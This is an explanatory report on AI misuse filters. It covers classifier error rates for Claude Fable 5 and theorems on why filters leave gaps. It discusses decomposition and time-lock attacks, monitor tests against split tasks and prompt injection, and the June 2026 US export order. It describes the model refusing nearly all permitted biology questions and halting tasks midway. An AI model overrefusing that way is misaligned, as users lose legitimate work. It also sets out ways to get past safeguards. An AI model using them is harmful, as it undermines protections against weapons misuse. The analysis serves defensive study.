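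Outside testers soon found that the fallbacks were unevenly spread. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

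Refusals can greatly lower a model's score in a specialist field while barely changing its overall average. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On the firm's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14 per cent to 74.92. On the hardest set of GPQA science questions, it fell from 93.18 per cent to 55.56, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered the questions that account for this drop, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37 per cent of the set.

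Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Users complained, and even after Anthropic loosened the filter, one observer joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. An interrupted task can be worse for the user than a refusal at the start, since hours of work may depend on the step that fails.

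#### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, interpret lab results and study biology, and could help doctors with more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

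If the first classifier blocked almost every biology question, a cut of 85 per cent leaves roughly one in seven still blocked. This is a rough estimate, because people may ask different questions once they expect an answer. The 85 per cent covers all fallbacks, mistaken or not, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining ones are false positives. Most of them may be dual-use questions that the classifier blocks as intended.

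The announcement gives no figure for misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but misses could still have risen slightly. Anthropic presents the change mainly as making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it probably did, since the new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail. But the company also accepted a narrower safety margin, which normally lets a few more harmful requests through.

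#### Later changes

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions, apparently the August reduction rather than a second one. Some users could also expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of one company told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions, so Anthropic had both a commercial and a scientific reason to loosen its filters.

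In cybersecurity, Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have become better at recognising content outside the margin. Anthropic also doesn't count deliberate blocks inside the margin as false positives. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

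Tests of what the Fable models' classifiers miss have focused more on cyberattacks than on biology. At launch, Anthropic reported that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that an outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests without success. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Later in June, Anthropic had to retrain the cyber classifier after Amazon's researchers found a way around it.

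### Comparing developers

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's two-tier biology filter but give no error rates for it. Nearly all the detailed numbers on chemical and biological filters come from Anthropic, which chose the tests, thresholds and definitions. Publishing these numbers exposes Anthropic to criticism that competitors avoid by publishing less, but the lack of figures from those competitors does not mean their filters make fewer errors.

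Outsiders can compare some false positives without a developer's cooperation by giving every model the same harmless questions. Vals AI's ranking does this indirectly. When refusals counted as failures, 93 other entries beat Fable 5 on the GPQA questions, but only one did when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Most of the 93 were presumably weaker at science and did better because they refused less. But a ranking by score can't separate refusals from wrong answers, so testers would need to report each separately for every subject.

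Misses are harder to compare. Testers need dangerous questions, experts who can judge the answers, and, for comparison, a version of each model without safeguards, which usually only its developer can supply.

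## Why no filter can foresee every request

Developers can retrain a classifier whenever testers find a gap in it, but they can only train it on requests that somebody has thought of. Several computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some gaps will always remain. Real filters and attackers only partly fit those assumptions.

Suppose a family is planning a surprise trip to Lisbon for Maya's birthday. Everyone uses the same AI assistant to prepare, and a filter is supposed to stop the assistant from telling Maya where they are going. The filter's makers trained it on questions about cities, hotels and airports. It could fail in three ways:

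- Maya likes photography and asks what time the sun will set on the first evening. The answer depends on the place, but nobody thought to include sunset times in the training examples. This is an unfamiliar request.
- Maya asks the assistant to write the destination in a code she has invented. This is a disguised request.
- Maya asks whether she needs a passport, whether the flight takes more than two hours, whether to pack for warm weather and whether she will be near the sea. Each answer is harmless, but together they leave only one possible city. This is combination.

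Training a filter on more varied examples helps it handle unfamiliar requests, and a more powerful filter can detect more disguised requests. Combining the answers to separate requests is harder to stop because it can work even when the filter classifies each request correctly.

### Requests unlike the training examples

Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers from written rules, so the classifiers learn mainly about the kinds of harm that the rule writers had in mind. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the full set of harmful aims as "unknowable in advance", which makes any written safety policy incomplete. The paper adds that benchmark scores probably overstate real safety, because attackers can be more inventive than the people who write tests.

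In their own experiments, for example, they tested monitors, which are AI systems that read an AI agent's work and flag anything harmful. In some test conversations, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Others contained a prompt injection, a harmful instruction that an outsider plants in an email or document the agent reads. Scores ran on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor told to judge the intent behind the whole conversation scored 0.96 on the split-up tasks but only 0.52 on the injections. A version told to judge the agent's own actions scored 0.95 on the split-up tasks and 0.99 on the injections.

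The problem was easy to fix once somebody knew about it. The danger lies in the time before anyone notices, which could be long. Learning from mistakes in this way is acceptable for a spam filter, but it may not be for a filter that guards against biological weapons.

A classifier doesn't need to have seen every request, however. One built from a language model starts with a lot of chemical knowledge and may well recognise a question about a toxin that wasn't in its training examples. Developers can also widen the safety margin, partly to guard against requests they haven't imagined.

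### Deciding what a program will do

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that disguise is a more basic problem for any filter that judges what a text means. They start with computer programs, because models write a lot of code and developers want to stop them from writing malware.

Some arguments that no filter can foresee every request rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how they are written. The theorem shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

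Suppose somebody had a perfect procedure for detecting programs that delete a user's files. Take a program that performs a harmless calculation, and add an instruction to delete the files when the calculation ends. The new program deletes files only if the calculation ends, so the procedure would also reveal whether it ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

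Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. They argue that filtering is still difficult in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect viruses whose authors try to hide them.

The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is always right. A cautious checker could sort programs into safe, harmful and uncertain, and block the uncertain ones too. It would block some harmless programs, but developers already accept false positives for other reasons. In cybersecurity, a program's purpose is often harder to determine than its behaviour. A program that encrypts every file on a computer could be ransomware or part of a backup system, and a filter could not distinguish the two even with a complete description of what the program does.

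### Answers in a private code

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need unlimited memory. It concerns a filter that reads only the model's answers, and it has three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer according to any reversible rule that the user gives it.
2. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden when the recipient can decode it.
3. The filter doesn't know which decoding rules the user has.

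Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text A and forbidden text B, there is a reversible rule that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. A model following this rule would output A in place of B. A user who knows the rule could recover B from A, so the filter has to forbid A, which contradicts the assumption that A is permitted. The filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

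In Maya's case, "It often rains in spring" could mean "You're going to Lisbon" to someone with the right codebook. To rule out such coded messages, a filter would have to block every mention of the weather.

The weak point of the argument is the step from "the user may know the rule" to "the filter has to forbid A". That step makes sense if the filter must never let a forbidden meaning through, but no developer works to that standard. A classifier acts on how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and an ordinary remark about rain is very unlikely to be a coded message. The filter can let the remark through and still stop more suspicious texts.

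The user also has to give the model the rule, usually in the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt along with the answer then has access to the rule too. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result, that a filter must permit everything or nothing, doesn't apply to such a filter, and Anthropic's newer classifiers all read the whole exchange. The filter still has to interpret the rule, which may be complicated.

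Complicated rules also cause trouble for attackers, because a model makes more mistakes when it has to follow them. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues found that disguised science questions got much less accurate answers. But this protection will probably weaken over time. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model connected to a tool for running code could apply such rules reliably, and today's models follow instructions much better than those available then.

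A developer could avoid the problem by limiting the model to answers approved in advance, but the model would then be something like a large lookup table and could no longer answer new questions.

### Puzzles that the filter has no time to solve

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this difference can leave a gap in the filter that no amount of training will close.

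Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Somebody can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long calculation to solve it, and using more computers at once doesn't help. The best-known version is:

s = r<sup>(2^t)</sup> mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a starting number, t sets the difficulty and s is the solution. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. To find s, a solver squares r and takes the remainder, then does the same to each result, for t steps in total.

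Suppose n is 77, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can take a shortcut. She multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 2<sup>10</sup> leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 directly. As far as cryptographers know, nobody else can find the shortcut in a reasonable time when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

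Ball and colleagues consider an attacker who locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve. They show that the locked request can look like random noise, and that the attacker can hide it in the random variation between ordinary prompts. A model with enough time can recover the request and answer it, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result requires several things:

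- Time-lock puzzles have to be as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved this, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the version above.
- The filter has to be much faster than the model. The proof doesn't cover a filter that is only slightly weaker.
- Innocent prompts have to be varied enough to hide the puzzle.
- The model has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds.

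The hardest requirement to meet is a model that looks for puzzles. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but not that any model on sale behaves this way. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

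They also argue that a filter imposed by an outside body would need to work for every model, so a single counterexample matters. This is a good argument against relying on a regulator's universal filter, but a weaker one against a developer's filter that only has to protect the model the developer trained. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went too far in reporting that the results should hold for "any filter-based alignment system".

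The gap also appears in practice. Quanta Magazine describes a later attack, inspired by the same idea but using a far simpler disguise, that got forbidden answers from several commercial models. In small tests, Ball and colleagues found that disguised requests usually got past two lightweight public filters more often than undisguised ones.

#### Reading the answer, or the model itself

A disguised question may still produce an answer in plain English, which an output filter can read. Ball and colleagues' second theorem applies to output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm nobody can recognise without a very long calculation. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. An expert can fairly easily recognise a detailed recipe for a nerve agent, so the theorem is more relevant to something like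 a complex plan whose harmful effects appear only when somebody carries it out.

The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so they don't cover linear probes, which read the model's activations. If the model has decoded a hidden request and is working on an answer, its activations should contain some trace of the subject, although nobody can guarantee that a probe will detect it.

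This affects the resources a good filter needs. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. Yet Anthropic's probe-based design adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. The two positions are less at odds than they seem, because a probe gets most of the benefit of the model's computation without repeating it.

#### Perfect filters and useful ones

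All these theorems are about whether a filter can be perfect, not how many people would find a gap, how long the search would take or how useful the answers would be. Most paid testers of Anthropic's newer classifiers found no serious flaws, and those who did typically spent dozens of hours on each one. Bank vaults can be opened too, and manufacturers rate them by how long they resist a skilled burglar with good tools.

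But filters give attackers an advantage that vaults don't, because someone who finds a way past a filter can publish it, and thousands of people can then use it with almost no effort until the developer notices. The time it takes to repair a flaw therefore matters as much as the time it takes to find one.

### Harmless answers that add up

Maya's four questions about packing and travel are not disguised, and the assistant can answer "yes" to each. No sensible filter would forbid that word. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, someone can extract any message from a model that has only two permitted replies, much as players of Twenty Questions identify an object from yes-or-no answers.

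Privacy researchers faced the same problem earlier. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, recall that organisations used to remove names from personal data and assume this made the data anonymous. Researchers then identified individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details, often using other public records.

Combination works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies single letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, because the user would already need to know the secret word to put them in order. Maya can work out the answer only because she has a list of likely cities and knows which are warm. An expert who lacks a few details can therefore gain much more from combination than a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

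Other AI models can supply some of this missing skill. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used a small, freely available model to split 50 dangerous biology questions into parts and assemble the answers. On its own, the small model did little better than guessing. GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak they tried raised this to 19 per cent, and splitting the questions raised it to 51 per cent.

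These were multiple-choice questions, so the small model only had to choose the correct answer from a list, which real projects don't provide. The result is still worrying because splitting worked much better than jailbreaks against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks better than any other model in the test. Better protection against jailbreaks may lead attackers to use splitting instead.

Because users can combine answers, a developer can also obey the law without preventing harm. Suppose a foreign engineer asks twenty questions about radar components, and no single answer contains technology that the export rules control. The developer can argue that it exported nothing controlled, even if the engineer can now put together a controlled design. The engineer also combines the answers in private, whereas officials could read the article in which Howard Morland combined his facts.

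### Measuring how much the answers reveal

If single answers can't be sorted into safe and dangerous, a developer could try to limit how much a whole set of answers reveals. In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues measure this by how much more confident the answers make somebody in a forbidden conclusion:

leakage = p<sub>after</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>after</sub> / p<sub>before</sub>)

Here p<sub>before</sub> and p<sub>after</sub> are the probabilities the person assigns to the forbidden conclusion before and after reading the answers. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The formula multiplies by p<sub>after</sub> because a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent matters far less than a rise from 10 to 90 per cent, although both are ninefold increases.

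Suppose Maya begins with 16 equally likely cities, and each answer rules out half of those that remain:

| Answers so far | Cities left | Probability of Lisbon | Total leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Passport, flight | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Passport, flight, weather | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Passport, flight, weather, sea | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Any of the four answers would reveal only 0.125 bits if Maya asked nothing else. But the answer about the sea would reveal a full bit to somebody who had already narrowed the choice to two cities. A developer doesn't know what a user has learned elsewhere, so it has to judge each answer by the most it could reveal to anyone.

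Glukhov and colleagues therefore define a safe filter as one that keeps the expected leakage from k exchanges below a limit, for every possible set of k questions and every starting belief the developer considers. If each answer leaks less than ε (epsilon) bits, the total leakage is at most k × ε, plus an allowance for any dependence between the answers. Maya's four answers can each leak up to 1 bit, so the maximum is 4 bits, which is the amount she learns.

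#### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe one filter that would meet such a limit. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and a blank reply the rest of the time, where:

t = ε / L

L is the most that any single unfiltered answer could reveal, and t is 1 if L is already below the limit. Assuming blank replies are worthless, the model's usefulness is provably t times its former level wherever the filter applies.

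Suppose the family wants Maya to learn at most 0.4 bits from her four questions. That allows 0.1 bits per answer. Since L is 1 bit, t is 0.1, and the assistant would answer one packing question in ten. If the filter also applied to Maya's brother, who booked the flights and only wants to know whether to bring a jumper, he would get a blank reply nine times out of ten.

Other filters may do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on any filter that meets the leakage bound. Honest users can learn a lot only if they want to know different things from the attacker, or if the answers make the attacker more confident in permitted conclusions. A toxicologist would lose a great deal of useful information because her questions overlap with a poisoner's, while a cook asking a chatbot about mustard would lose very little.

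This account explains well why dual-use subjects are so difficult, but it would be hard to turn into a working filter. To calculate L, a developer would need to know the most revealing question anyone could ask and everything the person asking might already believe. A developer could easily do this for 16 cities, but not for virology. The calculation also assumes that a blank reply reveals nothing, but silence can be a clue, as it was when American physicists withheld their papers.

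Glukhov and colleagues also used the leakage measure in an experiment with questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. In biology, splitting the questions extracted about twice as much forbidden information as a standard jailbreak and triggered fewer flags. The advantage was smaller in chemistry and, with one of the two attacking models, could have been due to chance.

### Long tasks

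An AI agent can work on a task for hours, sending messages and using software tools. A harmful task can therefore span dozens of steps within a single conversation. This gives a monitor more evidence, but the monitor also has to determine when to step in.

Pramod and colleagues count a monitor's first flag as well timed if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. In their example, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late.

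The study tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks split into steps, along with versions that had harmless steps mixed in. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless tasks. The table gives results for monitors built from Gemma 4, an openly available Google model, with the best threshold for each measure.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
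|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation helps a monitor catch harmful tasks split across several messages. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, which is less serious than it looks because an early flag still stops the harm. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, only one came before any harmful content had appeared.

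The 10 per cent allowance is a more serious problem, because a public service could hardly interrupt one harmless task in ten. Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers, by comparison, flag about 0.05 per cent of exchanges. With most of the models tested, the monitors also flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single AI model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools, so monitors may do better or worse with real users.

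### Requests spread over conversations and accounts

A user can also ask each question in a new conversation, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time never checks the questions together. Brown and colleagues describe fraudsters who used AI models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. The model's provider had to examine many conversations to find the pattern.

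Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that providers keep a record of each user's requests and judge them together. This can also clear innocent people, as Anthropic's review of flagged nuclear conversations did, but it requires storing conversations that many users would prefer to keep private.

Monitoring of this kind depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who use accounts that the provider can't connect. If four of Maya's relatives each ask the assistant one of her questions from their own phones, the provider's records are identical to those it would have if Maya borrowed the phones and asked the questions herself. No analysis of those records can therefore reveal whether one person has all four answers. Sun and colleagues prove that this also applies to anything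 the provider calculates from the requests, including the model's activations. A probe may help against a disguised request, but it can't detect people sharing answers elsewhere.

The provider can still block some requests, but it will also refuse innocent users who ask for the same things. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, 91 harmful programming tasks need 365 pieces in total, and there is one innocent request for each piece. Blocking one piece of every task would stop all the attacks but would also refuse 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or about 25 per cent. Stopping half the attacks would refuse half as many innocent requests.

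The provider does much better if innocent users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. It can then be stricter with new accounts. This advantage largely disappears if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a task needs m pieces, each attempt to get a piece succeeds with probability r, and the attacker can try R times for each. The chance of getting everything is:

(1 − (1 − r)<sup>R</sup>)<sup>m</sup>

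Suppose an attacker needs four pieces of information and each attempt to get one has a 50 per cent chance of success. An attacker who tries once for each piece gets all four about 6 per cent of the time. Five attempts at each piece raise the chance to 88 per cent, and ten raise it to over 99 per cent. The attacker also learns what the filter blocks from each refusal, while the provider doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or an innocent user.

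Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to refuse at most 1 per cent of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

That figure applies to tasks that Sun and colleagues already knew could be split successfully. They started with 491 tasks, and splitting produced a working program for only 262. In the rest, some of the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. Attackers can also check a program by running it, which makes software an unusually favourable case for them. Somebody assembling a laboratory method from twenty separate answers might need weeks to discover that one was wrong.

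According to Sun and colleagues, an effective defence must rely on more than the content of requests. A provider could reliably link each person's accounts, make new accounts expensive, or control how people use the answers. High prices would probably stop a lone amateur, but a state weapons programme could afford thousands of accounts.

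## Controlling who gets access instead of what is said

A government or developer can decide who may use a model, regardless of what they ask it. This is attractive because nobody has to define a dangerous answer or train a classifier to recognise one. A classifier also can't tell from the text of a question whether the person asking is American or French, or whether four accounts belong to one person. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried restricting access to two models that were already running, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either of them.

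### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, with classifiers that blocked most help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June.

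Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy brought it up on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' leading models.

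On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

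Anthropic shut out Americans too because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Even a slower check would have been difficult. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its product on Fable 5, employed developers who worked from Canada. Anthropic could have confirmed that its customer was American and still have sent answers to Canadians. To comply, it would have needed to identify each user itself or rely on its customers to do so.

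The order also restricted far more than dangerous content. A French student who wanted help with an essay lost access along with anyone who wanted help with an attack. The government did not have to define which answers were forbidden, because the order blocked all answers for most of the world's population.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's fullest public account, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

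Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tried could do this, including its small Haiku 4.5.

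Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, summarized the technique as "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). The request is a good example of dual use, though her summary makes the order look absurd. Programmers routinely make this request for honest reasons, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker who reads the repair learns where the flaw was.

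iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic's evidence is fairly strong on the vulnerabilities in the report, because other models could find them too, but weaker on what else the technique might have unlocked. An official would reasonably want to know what the same request could find in a harder codebase, where Fable 5 might catch flaws that Kimi K2.7 would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts.

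Officials also gave different reasons for the order. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Sacks spoke of Fable. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. A separate single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in the government raised this with it.

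In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, since a filter can be very strong overall and still have one serious gap, but it makes it harder to see why the gap justified cutting off every foreigner rather than giving the company a few days to close it.

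#### New danger or any danger

Much of the disagreement depends on what a government should measure. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests: whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and whether it simply has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. If GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, withholding Fable 5 denies an attacker very little. Under the second test, GPT-5.5's ability to find them would be a reason to restrict both models.

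Hoefer thinks the case for the second test is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The test is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But nearly every leading model has some sensitive ability, so the test could cover almost all of them.

The argument about irreversible spread is much stronger for published weights than for a model that its developer hosts. Anthropic switched off both models within hours, and could have done so a week later if the evidence had got worse. Waiting carried some risk, because attackers would still have known about any flaws they found in the meantime. But a government that can stop a service at any time has less reason to act before it has examined the evidence.

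### Eighteen days offline

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reports that there were roughly 100 of these partners, including companies and federal agencies. The approved organisations were American, but their foreign employees could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

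The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so the government allowed a hundred organisations to use the version with fewer safeguards while the public still couldn't use Fable 5, which had more. That makes sense if the aim is to choose who gets access, because the government had picked these organisations by name and could not do the same for Fable 5's customers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its false positives also interrupted ordinary programming more often for users everywhere. The dispute over who could use the models thus seems to have ended largely with a change to what the filter blocks.

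### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

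The second ground, a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, doesn't obviously justify an order requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. On the first ground, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. In the same letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether other companies' models had the same capability. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that letters like the department's didn't need one.

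A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. The government could have had three different things in mind:

| Possible export | Does an ordinary user receive it? | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | They stay on the company's servers, so a control would mostly affect staff |
| Particular answers | Yes | The letter didn't identify any answers or the listed items they concerned |
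| Use of the running model | Yes, as a service | BIS has long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

Rozenshtein thinks the weights most clearly count as controlled technology, because they are the technology itself. He also thinks that some of a model's answers could count, much as Just Security argued in 2025. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the dangerous answers didn't exist yet, so the order at most restricted potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

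The order is best described as stopping use of the running model, which is the kind of restriction hardest to reconcile with BIS's own past positions. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies rely widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the agency's website on June 30.

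The government's best reply is probably based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough questions can reproduce much of a model's ability, using the model might amount to gradually receiving it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a controlled release.

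The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user but less so for an organised group. Anthropic describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts, so the danger isn't just theoretical. This supports restricting bulk use but does little to justify banning a single question from Toronto.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the exemption for widely available software might have covered Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could not easily have combined that defence with the argument that a user who chats with Fable 5 doesn't receive the model. If chatting doesn't give one user the model, letting millions of people chat with it doesn't make the model public either. The argument about remote use seems the stronger of the two.

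The US government could also restrict access through sanctions law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so its officials have experience restricting access to something that stays on a server. However, the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The statute also targets particular adversaries, so it would again be hard to justify an order covering everyone without US citizenship or residence.

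### A bill, a lawsuit and a rule on chips

On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote use (CM Trade Law, 2026). Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already had. The bill is suggestive evidence, but legislators sometimes pass laws to settle doubts about whether an agency already has a power.

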